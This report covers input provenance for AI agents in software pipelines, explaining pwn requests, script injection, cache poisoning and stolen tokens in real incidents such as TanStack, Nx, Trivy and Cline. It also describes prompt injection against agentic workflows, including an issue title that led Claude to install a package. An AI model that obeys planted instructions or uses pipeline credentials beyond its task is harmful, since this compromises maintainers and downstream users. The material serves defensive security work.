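# Input provenance requirements for AI agents in automated pipelines

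## What is input provenance, and why does an agent in a pipeline need it?

Input provenance is a record of who wrote a piece of content, which channel it arrived through, what review it passed and whether it has changed since. Software projects have begun to need these records because they now run AI agents in their pipelines. A pipeline is automation that builds, tests, reviews or releases software when something happens in a repository (the store of a project's code and its history). Such an agent reads text from anyone who writes to the project, and it often holds credentials that can change the code or publish a release. If the agent cannot tell a maintainer's request from a stranger's, the stranger may be able to use the agent's access.

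The example here is a small, imaginary but ordinary open-source library for parsing dates. Its code is on GitHub, and only its two maintainers can change it. Everyone else is an outsider, who can open issues (bug reports and requests), comment, and propose changes. The maintainers publish releases to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. A few thousand other programs depend on the library, so a bad release would affect many of them.

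### How a pipeline run works

The date library uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. GitHub defines a workflow as a configurable automated process, and the maintainers write each workflow in a file in the repository. The library has three: one tests every proposed change, one labels new issues, and one builds and publishes a release when a maintainer marks a new version. The event that starts a run is its trigger. Each run consists of one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps on a single machine, called the runner. A step either executes a script or calls an action, which is a reusable component. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, so files left on one machine do not carry over to the next.

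At the start of every job, GitHub creates a credential called a token, which works only in the job's repository and expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The token's permissions determine whether it can only read the repository or also write to it. Maintainers can store other credentials, such as a password for a cloud service, as secrets. These often stay valid for a long time, and OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that an attacker who gets code to run inside a job can copy them. A privileged job is one that holds secrets, or a token that can change the repository or publish software.

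The date library could store its PyPI upload key as a secret. A newer option, which removes the need for a stored key, is OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. The maintainers tell PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish. When the release job runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived signed identity token. PyPI checks the token against the registered details and returns an upload key, which according to PyPI is valid for 15 minutes. This leaves much less for a thief to steal, but it does not show where the job's inputs came from. The sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* lists the repository, branch, commit, workflow, triggering event and the account behind the run, but has no field for anything the job read while running. A release job steered by an outsider can therefore still present a valid identity.

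Workflows do keep one store between runs, a shared cache of downloaded components, because downloading them again for every test is slow. GitHub documents that a run looks for saved files under its own branch (a parallel line of the code's history) and then under the default branch, the project's main line. Until June 2026, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, a run that an outsider had triggered and influenced could write to the default branch's cache, and a later, trusted run would restore those files and execute them with its own secrets. The files no longer carried a record of where they came from. GitHub now gives such runs read-only access to that cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts them. npm, the package registry for JavaScript, still tells publishers never to use caching in release builds.

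### Two triggers for pull requests

An outsider who wants to fix a bug in the date library copies the repository (a fork), changes the code in that copy, and proposes the change in a pull request. GitHub's *Fix to improve security around creation of pull requests in public repos* (2023) calls this the common open-source workflow. The maintainers want the tests to run before they spend time reading the proposal, so they deliberately run a stranger's code.

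The ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, makes this tolerable by limiting the job's access. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the run uses the merge commit, which is the project's code with the proposed change applied. The workflow file also comes from that commit, so the outsider can rewrite the pipeline's instructions. GitHub therefore supplies only a read-only token and withholds the secrets.

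GitHub (2020) acknowledged that this protection made it very difficult to label or reply to pull requests from forks, because both tasks require write permission and the token was read-only. GitHub therefore added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which responds to the same events but takes the workflow and code from the project rather than the fork. Since the outsider does not control those files, GitHub gives the job the secrets and a token that can write.

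At first, GitHub ran the project's workflow from the branch that the pull request proposed to change. An outsider chooses that branch, so an outdated workflow on a forgotten branch could still run. GitHub now always uses the default branch, and it changed the checks that guard deployment secrets to match (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
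|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The proposed merge, under the outsider's control | The project's default branch |
| Code that a checkout fetches by default | The proposed merge | The default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can write |
| Stored secrets | Withheld | Available |
| Cache | Can write, but only outside the default branch's cache | Can only read the default branch's cache, unless the workflow opts out |

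The second trigger is safe as long as the job never runs the outsider's code. Workflow authors break that condition for understandable reasons, for instance because the tests need a password to fetch a private component. They have the job copy the pull request's files onto the runner, which is harmless in itself, but a later step builds or tests those files and so runs the outsider's code with the project's credentials. This is a pwn request, and several well-known compromises began with one. Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson (2026), who work on security for the Python ecosystem, insist in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that the maintainers who fell victim were not careless, because the unsafe workflow differs from the safe one by one line.

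GitHub has since tightened the defaults. In June, it changed its standard checkout action to refuse the common forms of pwn request (GitHub, 2026). It then announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that it would block the trigger itself in public repositories, except where a project's policy allows it. A workflow can still fetch the outsider's code by other means, and a privileged job triggered by an issue comment can have the same flaw.

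GitHub's rule for workflows that must handle an outsider's files in a privileged job is to inspect the code as data and never execute it. A careful author can follow this rule with conventional scripts, but it is much harder to define what counts as following it when the workflow uses an agent.

### What an agent adds

Suppose the date library's maintainers replace their labelling script, which looks for words such as "crash" in issue titles, with a language model that reads each new issue and decides which labels fit. The pipeline is now an agentic workflow, in which a language-model agent reads content and acts through tools. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an agent typically works with. Its task combines the maintainers' instructions with material from the run, such as issue text,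 comments, logs and repository files. Its tools may include editing files, executing shell commands, posting comments and applying labels. It may also inherit the job's token and any outside credentials.

The old script handled every title the same way, whatever the title contained. The agent chooses its next action partly on the basis of what it has just read, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an outsider might file a plausible bug report that includes a sentence asking the agent to do something other than labelling. The model receives the maintainers' instructions and the outsider's report as text in the same input, so it has to infer from wording and context which to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong. This can happen without running any of the outsider's code,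 even when the runner, the token and the network are all working as designed. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness entirely to how the model interprets the text.

The damage depends on which credentials the job holds. If its token can only apply labels, a deceived agent mislabels some issues, but if the token can write to the repository, the agent might change the code that thousands of other programs install.

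Agents of this kind are already common. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that refer to the three best-known agent actions and found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts include files whether or not the workflow is active or an outsider can trigger it, so the number of exposed projects must be smaller. Even so, Wang and colleagues gathered 13,392 agentic workflows from 10,792 repositories using a different collection method.

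They also examined 1,033 actions from the AI-assisted category of GitHub's marketplace and from keyword searches, and found that only 21 offered an explicit control over who may call them. Of the 1,033, 301 did not use a language model, but even if all 21 were among the other 732, the share would be below 3%. So in most cases the author of each workflow has to decide whose text may reach the model, and the date library's maintainers may not realise they need to.

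### The four parts of input provenance

To make that decision well, the maintainers need to know four things about a piece of content, and none can substitute for another.

An input's author is the account that wrote it, together with that account's standing in the project. GitHub shows who posted an issue or comment, but that person may not have written the text. For example, a maintainer may paste an outsider's bug report into a new issue, which GitHub then shows under the maintainer's account.

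The channel is the route by which content reached the agent: an issue, a comment, a file in a pull request, the cache, or a web page. Isbarov and colleagues show how much the route can matter even when the author is the same. If an outsider writes an instruction in a pull request's description, the agent receives it as ordinary user text, and the leading models increasingly resist instructions planted there. But the outsider can instead put the instruction in a configuration file on the pull request's branch, and in the workflows they studied, the agent's software loads that file as guidance from the project's owner before the review begins.

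Review means what a person checked, and for what purpose. GitHub may ask a maintainer to approve a run before tests start on a fork's pull request, but it introduced those approvals to stop strangers from wasting computing time. A maintainer who approves a run has not necessarily read the proposal with an agent in mind. Isbarov and colleagues point out that when an agent starts only after approval, refusing the run blocks the attack but also denies the contributor the service, while granting it restores the exposure. An entry marked "approved" is therefore of little use unless it also specifies what the maintainer approved.

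The last part is whether the content has changed since that review. For example, a maintainer may approve a pull request on Monday, and the outsider may add another commit on Tuesday. The approval covers only Monday's version, but an agent that fetches the latest files will read Tuesday's. A pipeline can catch this by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the reviewed version and comparing it with the fingerprint of the content the agent is about to open.

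A complete record of all four would still not show whether the content is harmless. In April 2026 an attacker got a malicious release of the Python package elementary-data onto PyPI. The release was authentic in that it came from the project's real pipeline. According to Fiedler and Larson, one of the project's workflows inserted the text of comments directly into a script, so a comment on a pull request ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and mark a new release, which the project's own automation then published. A signed statement of where and how the release was built, the kind of evidence the SLSA specification grades, could have been fully accurate.

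Content from an unknown source can be useful. For example, an anonymous user with a new account might report that the date library misreads 29 February and list the inputs that show it. The maintainers can run those inputs themselves, so the reporter's identity hardly matters. Real projects depend on reports from people they do not know. When Wang and colleagues disclosed 187 previously unknown flaws to the maintainers of agentic workflows, 26 replied, and 24 of the cases had led to an accepted report or a fix by the time the paper was written. A pipeline that discarded everything from outsiders would lose reports like these.

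So the date library's maintainers cannot sort inputs into safe and unsafe by origin alone. They have two questions to answer, and the first is what the agent may read. A labelling agent has to read outsiders' issues to do its job, but an agent that drafts release notes could rely solely on changes that a maintainer has already merged.

The other question is what the agent may do after reading, which a list of the documents it opened only partly answers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supports it, and notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. If the labelling agent reads a stranger's issue and then tries to edit the release workflow, the issue may well have prompted the edit, but it doesn't give the agent authority to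 make it.

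## How did outsiders' input come to run with privileged credentials?

Outsiders were taking over release pipelines before maintainers put agents in them, and none of the compromises described here needed an agent on the victim's side. The compromises differ in how the outsider's input reached a privileged job. Some jobs ran code from a pull request. Others pasted an outsider's text into a shell script, a list of commands for the operating system. At TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications, an outsider's files sat in a shared cache for almost eight hours until a release job restored and ran them.

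### Code from a pull request

A pwn request exploits a mistake in a project's workflow, not a flaw in GitHub's software. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, so an attacker can automate the search for this mistake. In a notice dated 1 March, Openwall (2026) warned of hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that was scanning public repositories for unsafe workflows and exploiting the ones it found.

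OffSeq's *An AI-Powered Bot Actively Exploiting GitHub Actions* lists five techniques, only one of which targeted an AI agent, and reports that the bot stole a token with write permission from one of GitHub's most popular repositories. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* records the theft at awesome-go, a directory of software written in Go. StepSecurity shows the kind of workflow responsible. The workflow fetched the pull request's copy of the repository and ran a script from that copy to check the quality of contributions, so the outsider who opened the pull request supplied the script.

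At project-akri, the bot edited an existing script in its pull request, and the workflow ran the edited version. Upwind calls this direct script injection, but the failure was the same as at awesome-go because the outsider's code arrived as a file.

A second campaign, prt-scan, relied on volume. HEAL Security dates its start to 11 March 2026 and counts more than 500 malicious pull requests from six accounts, all with the same title about updating the build configuration. One account opened over 475 of them within 26 hours. VPNCentral's *New GitHub Actions attack chain hides in fake CI updates* identifies the weakness as `pull_request_target` combined with a checkout of the outsider's code. These figures are for attempts, and many of the targets may not have had the weakness. In 2026, the same weakness let an attacker into kubernetes-el, an add-on for managing computing clusters from the Emacs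 text editor.

The victims' pipelines had access to the author's identity, since GitHub's record of a pull request identifies both the fork and the account that opened the pull request. But the workflows received their credentials based on the type of event that triggered them, and they had no step that withheld those credentials when the code came from a fork.

### Text pasted into a script

A workflow may also need text from the event that started it, such as an issue's title to write in a log. The workflow's author can put a placeholder in the script, which GitHub replaces with the real title before the shell runs. The shell then receives a single program in which nothing marks the words that came from a stranger. If the title contains shell syntax, the shell executes it. The elementary-data attacker got in this way, through the text of a comment.

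The remedy is to pass the title to the script as a separate value, which the shell then handles as data. Authors have to remember to do this for all text that an outsider can choose, and some of it is easy to overlook. Upwind's list of hackerbot-claw's targets includes a Microsoft repository where the bot put its commands in a branch name and a DataDog repository where it put them in a file name.

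In August 2025 an attacker used the same weakness against Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, in an incident known as s1ngularity. One of Nx's workflows ran on `pull_request_target` and pasted the pull request's title into a shell script. The maintainers had already removed the flawed workflow from the main branch, but an old branch still contained it, and at the time GitHub let an outsider choose which branch's workflow ran. The attacker used the old workflow to reach Nx's publishing credentials and released malicious versions of Nx on npm.

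A year later, someone tried script injection on many projects at once. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) relays The Register's report on research by the security company Radware. On 1 September 2026, at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments appeared in 61 public repositories, 77 of them within 43 minutes. Each contained a shell command meant to collect the job's credentials. Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases, but could not say whether the attacker had changed any code.

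The attacker in this campaign hid each command in an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out when it displays a post. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would have seen nothing odd, while the workflow received the full text. A record of review would therefore have to show whether the reviewer saw the raw text or only the displayed page.

The posts also came from 74 accounts, many with real histories of software development. Radware thinks one person was behind them all and had probably taken over many of the accounts. A pipeline that trusted established accounts more than new ones might have let these posts through.

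### The TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used a pull request to plant files in TanStack's cache, then used the cache to reach its release job. The researcher Adnan Khan had described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024. That December, attackers poisoned the build cache of Ultralytics, a Python computer vision package, and got malicious releases onto PyPI. Fiedler and Larson cite an analysis that traces the Ultralytics attack to a `pull_request_target` workflow too.

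TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, describes three chained weaknesses in a postmortem he wrote on the day of the attack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*: a pwn request, a poisoned cache, and the theft of an identity token from the runner's memory. In his view, the attack needed all three.

#### The pull request

A TanStack workflow measured how each proposed change would affect the size of its packages. It ran on `pull_request_target`, fetched the proposed merge and built it. The attacker forked the repository on 10 May, using an unrelated name so that searches for forks would miss it, and opened a pull request the next morning.

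GitHub held back the project's ordinary tests, which used the safer `pull_request` trigger and ran without secrets, because a maintainer had to approve the run first and nobody ever did. The size-measuring workflow ran with privileged credentials, but it started without approval because it used `pull_request_target`, which the approval rule did not cover.

At 11:11 UTC the attacker added a commit with a malicious file, and the build executed it. The commit's author was listed as "claude", an identity the attacker had made up, with no connection to Anthropic's model. Whoever creates a commit can write anything in the author field, so a pipeline can identify the author only from the account that GitHub authenticated.

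The size-measuring workflow guarded against part of the danger. A comment in the file described the build job as untrusted and said it should have read-only permissions, and a separate job posted the results. But the runner saves cached files with its own internal credential, which the permissions setting does not control, and GitHub gave the run access to the main branch's cache. The workflow's author knew that strangers' code would run there but recorded this only in a comment for human readers, and nothing in the pipeline marked the job's saved files as coming from untrusted code.

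#### The cache

At 11:29 the job saved a 1.1-gigabyte store of downloaded components, which now included the attacker's files. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request to match the main branch and closed it, so a maintainer who opened it afterwards would have seen no changed files.

TanStack's release workflow looks up its cached package store by a key computed from the project's list of exact dependencies. The attacker had arranged for the store to be saved under the key that the next release would compute. A matching key indicates which packages the store should contain, but not who saved it, which run produced it, or whether its files still match what the package registry supplied. The release job restored the store without any of that information.

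#### The identity token

At 19:15 a maintainer merged another contributor's unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the store and ran the attacker's files, which searched the runner's memory and took the OIDC token that the job used to identify itself to npm. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the attacker's code could already upload packages to npm directly.

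The first uploads reached npm at 19:20:39. The maintainer had meanwhile merged another fix, which started a second release run with the same poisoned store. That run's uploads reached npm at 19:26:14. The attacker had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, in under six minutes.

According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, the uploads used TanStack's genuine publishing arrangement with npm, and nobody had modified the publishing workflow. npm could confirm that the repository, workflow and branch were correct, but not which program in the job had used the publishing token. Linsley points out that once a project sets up this arrangement, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain such a token, and nobody reviews the individual releases.

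| Link in the chain | What the pipeline could confirm | What it had no record of |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The type of event and the account that opened the pull request | Whether anyone had reviewed the code before the build ran it |
| Cache | That the store's key matched the project's dependencies | Which run had saved the files, and whether someone had altered them |
| Identity token | The repository, workflow and branch | Which code used the token, and what that code had come from |

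Linsley wrote within hours of the attack and left some questions open, including whether the logs would confirm that the size-measuring workflow's setup step had called the caching action. The advisory describes the same chain of events, but it also appeared within hours and came from the same investigation.

#### Detection and damage

Anyone who installed an affected version ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program also looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to infect them. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the organisations affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the incident stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

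An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50. Linsley attributes the quick detection partly to luck, because the attacker's code had broken the tests and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. It also could not withdraw most of the malicious versions itself, because npm does not allow withdrawal when other packages depend on them.

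Someone could have found the flaw earlier by reading the workflow files. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) states that the company's analysis tool flagged the full chain on 16 April, 25 days before the attack. The tool found that a workflow running strangers' code shared a cache with a workflow that could publish. The date deserves some caution because the company is describing its own product after the event, but the reasoning is sound and required no knowledge of the attacker.

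### When the attacker already has a credential

Input provenance helps less against someone who has stolen a maintainer's access. GitHub observes that supply-chain attacks often start with phishing campaigns against maintainers. If an attacker signed in as one of the date library's two maintainers and committed malicious code, an accurate record would show that the code came from a maintainer's account, and the pipeline would treat it as trusted.

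*Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. In February, they used a pwn request to steal the token of a powerful service account. Aqua did not fully replace its credentials. On 19 March, the attackers redirected most of the version tags of two Trivy actions to malicious commits. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that a project can move from one commit to another. Other projects' pipelines that called the actions by a redirected tag ran the malicious code the next time they started.

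The compromise then spread to LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models. Fiedler and Larson report that a LiteLLM token leaked through the compromised Trivy dependency and that malicious releases followed on PyPI. Accounts differ on who began the attacks. Trent attributes the February theft to a group called TeamPCP, while OffSeq attributes the takeover of Trivy's repository to hackerbot-claw.

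A rule against running outsiders' code in privileged jobs could have prevented the February theft. But by March the attackers were using the project's own access, so a record of author and channel would have shown Trivy as the source. The projects that used Trivy could still have checked whether the code had changed. A pipeline that calls an action by its commit hash keeps running that commit even if someone moves the tag.

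### What GitHub changed, and what remains open

In November 2025 GitHub announced that `pull_request_target` would always use the default branch's workflow, a change that closed the route the Nx attacker had taken. GitHub acknowledged that attackers had exploited flawed workflows on old branches after maintainers had fixed the default branch and believed the problem solved. Since the change took effect on 8 December 2025, fixing the default branch has been enough. The change gives no protection when the default branch itself contains the flaw, as TanStack's did five months later.

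Version 7 of the checkout action introduced the June 2026 default that refuses common pwn requests. The default covers `pull_request_target` and also `workflow_run`, a trigger that starts one workflow after another, when a pull request event started the earlier one. GitHub planned to extend the refusal to older supported versions on 16 July. Workflows that follow a major version, such as "version 4", received it automatically, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Workflows that name an exact release or commit need a manual upgrade.

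TanStack's workflow would have fallen into this gap. The new default refuses the kind of checkout it used, but the workflow named release 6.0.2 exactly, so the automatic update would not have reached it. The gap is awkward because naming an exact commit also protects against moved tags like Trivy's. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack adopted that defence for all its actions after the attack. Projects that do this have to install security improvements deliberately.

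The refusal does not cover code fetched with other download tools, runs started by a comment, or code from an unrelated repository. Workflow authors can also switch it off when a privileged job needs a fork's code.

The cache restriction, also from June, would have stopped the TanStack attack at its second step, because the size-measuring job could not have written to the main branch's cache. GitHub lets a workflow's author restore write access, but warns that doing so on `pull_request_target` brings the risk back. Because the restriction works by limiting who can write to the cache, a release job that restores a store still relies on whichever runs were allowed to save it.

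GitHub (2026) also introduced policies that let administrators list which events may start workflows and who may trigger those events. The default block on `pull_request_target` is one such policy. GitHub first planned to enforce it on 2 November 2026, then postponed it to 2 December and scheduled two two-hour trial blocks between those dates. The block does not apply to private repositories or to workflows started by comments.

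These changes don't affect how placeholders insert text into scripts, so a workflow like elementary-data's would still run an outsider's comment as code unless its administrators had restricted who could start it. TechRepublic reports that GitHub now also holds runs it considers suspicious until a repository owner approves them. That may catch some attacks, but the owner has to recognise the danger, and in the September campaign the dangerous text was invisible on the issue's page.

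Since May 2026, npm has offered optional staged publishing, which addresses the last step of the TanStack attack. When a project uses it, a new version is not released until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, so a token stolen from a pipeline is not enough to release anything. For a small project like the date library, this would add a manual step to each release, but the check would not depend on the pipeline.

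TanStack switched off its caches and replaced `pull_request_target` with `workflow_run`, according to Masiero. The new trigger has a similar weakness because a `workflow_run` job also holds the project's credentials and may receive files that an earlier run built from a fork. GitHub advises treating such files as untrusted data. TanStack's maintainers also discussed accepting pull requests by invitation only but worried about deterring newcomers, who often start with a pull request and later become maintainers.

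Most of GitHub's measures still base a run's level of trust on the event that started it. This is a reasonable starting point, because an event that only maintainers can cause usually concerns code they have accepted. TanStack's release job started when a maintainer merged a legitimate fix, but it then executed files that a stranger had saved that morning. In the pwn requests and script injections, the stranger caused the event directly, and the job held credentials because the workflow granted them for that type of event. In all these cases, the trigger determined the job's privileges, and nobody tracked the origin of the code, text or cached files the job then used.

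## What changes when an AI agent reads outsiders' text?

Passing an issue's title to a script as a separate value reliably prevents script injection because the shell has a fixed grammar, in which certain characters end one command or begin another. Those characters have no such effect in a title that is kept out of the text the shell parses.

A language model has no such grammar and responds to what the text means. Quotation marks around the issue's title, or a line announcing that a stranger wrote it, only give the model more text to interpret. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) describes a workflow that Google used to sort issues for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The workflow put each issue's title and body into environment variables, which protect a shell by keeping the text separate from the command, and referred to those variables in the prompt. This prevented command injection, but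 the model still received the outsider's words and could act on them.

Outsiders' text also has to influence a labelling agent, or the agent can't do its job. If someone reports that the date library crashes on 29 February, the report should affect which label the agent picks. The maintainers want the text to affect only the label, and no form of quoting can express that limit. They have to impose it through the tools they give the agent and what the pipeline does with its answer.

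### Two paths from an issue to the repository

Wang and colleagues call this flaw agentic workflow injection and describe two forms of it. In Prompt-to-Agent, an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that has tools, and the agent uses them as the outsider wanted. In Prompt-to-Script, the text influences what a model writes, and an ordinary script later in the workflow acts on that output, so the model doesn't need any tools.

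One example is a simplified version of a workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opened an issue, the first job inserted its title and body into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels and return them as a structured list. A second job read the list and applied each label. The setting that controls who may start the agent contained a wildcard, so anyone with a GitHub account could start it.

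Both paths are possible in this workflow. An outsider's issue might cause Codex to execute a command instead of choosing labels, which is Prompt-to-Agent. Or Codex might change nothing itself but return the labels the outsider wanted, which the second job would then apply.

A wrong label is often trivial, but some projects use a label as a sign of approval, and their workflows check for it before an agent may start. A labelling agent able to apply that label could give the approval itself.

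The second path can also lead to code execution. GitHub's template for summarising new issues sent the title and body to a model, then pasted the model's summary into a shell script. A stray quotation mark in the summary could make the shell treat the rest as commands. This last step was script injection, and the usual fix does work there. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary as a separate value.

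Quoting does not help when the model's answer is well formed but wrong. Google published an example workflow in which Gemini read a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. The workflow validated the labels but did not check that the numbers belonged to the batch, so one outsider's issue could change the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but more than 100 other workflows had already adopted the example or a close variant.

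### The five taint rules

Wang and colleagues use taint tracking to find such paths without running the workflows. They mark data as tainted if an untrusted source may have influenced it, and anything derived from that data is tainted too. They represent each workflow as a graph whose points are values and operations and whose arrows show where data can flow.

In their notation, τ(u) = ⊤ means the value u is tainted, and u ⇝ v means data can flow from u to v. Src is the set of values an outsider can control. A is one use of an AI action, Prompt(A) is its prompt inputs, and Output(A) is what the model returns. Agentic is the set of actions whose model has tools. Snk, in the version given here, is the set of later operations that can change something, such as editing an issue or pushing code.

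| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | Anything an outsider can write starts out tainted. |
| 2 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | Whatever a tainted value flows into becomes tainted. |
| 3 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → Prompt-to-Agent | A tainted value in the prompt of a model with tools is a Prompt-to-Agent flaw. |
| 4 | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | If a model's prompt is tainted, so is everything it returns. |
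| 5 | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk → Prompt-to-Script | A tainted answer that reaches an operation able to change something is a Prompt-to-Script flaw. |

In the Codex workflow, rule 1 marks the issue's title and body, and rule 2 carries the mark into the prompt. Rule 3 reports the first path because Codex has tools. Rule 4 marks the list of labels that Codex returns, and rule 2 carries that mark into the second job. Rule 5 reports the second path when the script applies the labels.

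Conventional taint analysis has no equivalent of rule 4. It follows data that one step copies or transforms into another, but a model's answer may contain none of the words that shaped it. Nobody can tell from the answer whether a planted sentence affected it, so the rule marks everything. This is a deliberate overestimate, but without the rule, the researchers' program found only 103 of the 496 flaws they had confirmed, and none on the second path.

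### How common the flaw is

The program, TaintAWI, needs a list of which inputs to each action become a prompt and which outputs come from a model. The researchers had a language model extract this list from the documentation and settings of the 1,033 actions in their study. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Of the 1,033 actions, 453 accepted a prompt and 371 passed on a model's output, but only 21 let a workflow's author restrict who could call them. Among the ten actions that accounted for most of the use, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's main actions had such a control, and a wildcard turns it off in both.

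TaintAWI then analysed the 13,392 workflows and found a tainted path in 881. In 362 of these, a check on the caller or a similar guard blocked the path, which left 519 reports. The researchers reviewed every report and judged 496 to be exploitable and 23 to be false alarms. Of the 496, 343 were new, and others had already publicly reported the remaining 153, which the projects had not fixed.

The researchers chose to disclose the 187 new cases that looked most likely to be in active use. In 102 of these, the repository had no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first had to ask the maintainers to create one. They formally reported the other 85, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases when the paper was written.

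"Exploitable" here means a reviewer found an open path an outsider could reach. The figure doesn't show how often a particular model would follow a planted instruction, and many of the consequences would be mild. GitHub operations such as labelling and commenting appear in 391 of the 496 cases, while 307 involve shell commands or other tools. TaintAWI also misses some flaws. The researchers sampled 400 reports that other scanners had made and TaintAWI had not, and found that 13 were real flaws.

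Agents account for fewer of the cases than the term "agentic workflow" suggests. Of the 496 cases, 393 used GitHub's AI Inference, an action that by default sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. Most of the cases the study found therefore came from scripts that trusted a model's answer, and 93 of the reports involved copies of GitHub's old summary template. A project that only asks a model for a summary can have the same problem, even if its maintainers don't think they are running an agent.

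In 429 cases, the tainted text was an issue's title or body. An attacker needs a fork and some working code to make a pwn request, but anyone who can write a bug report can open an issue.

### Warnings in the prompt

Many of the vulnerable workflows included an instruction to the model to ignore any attempt at prompt injection. Wang and colleagues count a guard only if it stops an outsider's text from reaching the model, for example by checking the author's standing or requiring a maintainer's approval, so they don't count these warnings. With a warning alone, the model still reads the attack, and the defense depends on the model following the warning instead.

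It makes sense to count a permission check as a safeguard, since it gives the same result every time, and to treat a warning to the model as a possible extra. Leading models increasingly resist instructions planted in ordinary text, as Isbarov and colleagues found, and a clear warning may well help. But a warning only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, and an attacker can easily open another issue with different wording. The maintainers can't predict which wording will work.

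Workflow authors rarely add effective guards themselves. Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, only 56 had an effective guard written by the workflow's author, while 335 had one from the action's own settings. So whether a project is protected depends largely on the default the action's developer chose.

The researchers' advice on fetching text is less convincing. They suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and having it fetch the text with a restricted command, which keeps the outsider's words out of the maintainers' instructions. Daelman tested Claude Code Action with its caller check switched off and found that an attacker could almost always extract a privileged token, even when Claude had fetched the text itself. Fetching the text separately may make it easier for a model to recognise it as data, but the model still reads it. TaintAWI's rules also follow values through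 the workflow file, where the fetched text never appears, so a workflow could pass the analysis and remain exposed.

### The attack on Cline

Attackers have already used a weakness of this kind to reach a published package. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that had Claude analyse each new issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

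The maintainers had limited the triage job's token to writing to issues and reading the code. Adnan Khan (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that the only secret directly exposed was the key for Anthropic's service. But the cache offered a way around these limits, as it would at TanStack three months later. The triage workflow ran on the default branch and shared its cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test builds. An attacker who controlled the triage job could evict the saved components and leave altered ones for the release job to restore.

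The nightly job's publishing tokens gave as much access as those for ordinary releases. The editor marketplaces tied each token to the publisher, so a token that could publish the test version could also publish the main version. On npm, both versions were the same package.

Khan, who discovered the flaw, tried the first step on a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that presented installing a package as a routine step before triage could continue, and Claude complied in every attempt. When a package is installed, the package manager can run scripts that the package's author put inside, and Claude had no opportunity to inspect them first. An outsider therefore only had to persuade Claude to install the package to get their code run.

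Khan reported this privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded this to the company, which replied that it had revoked everything.

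On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to GitLab's copy of the official advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), this version differed from the previous release in only one file, which had an added script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. Cline published a clean version and revoked the right token about eight hours later. The harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the script could have installed any other program.

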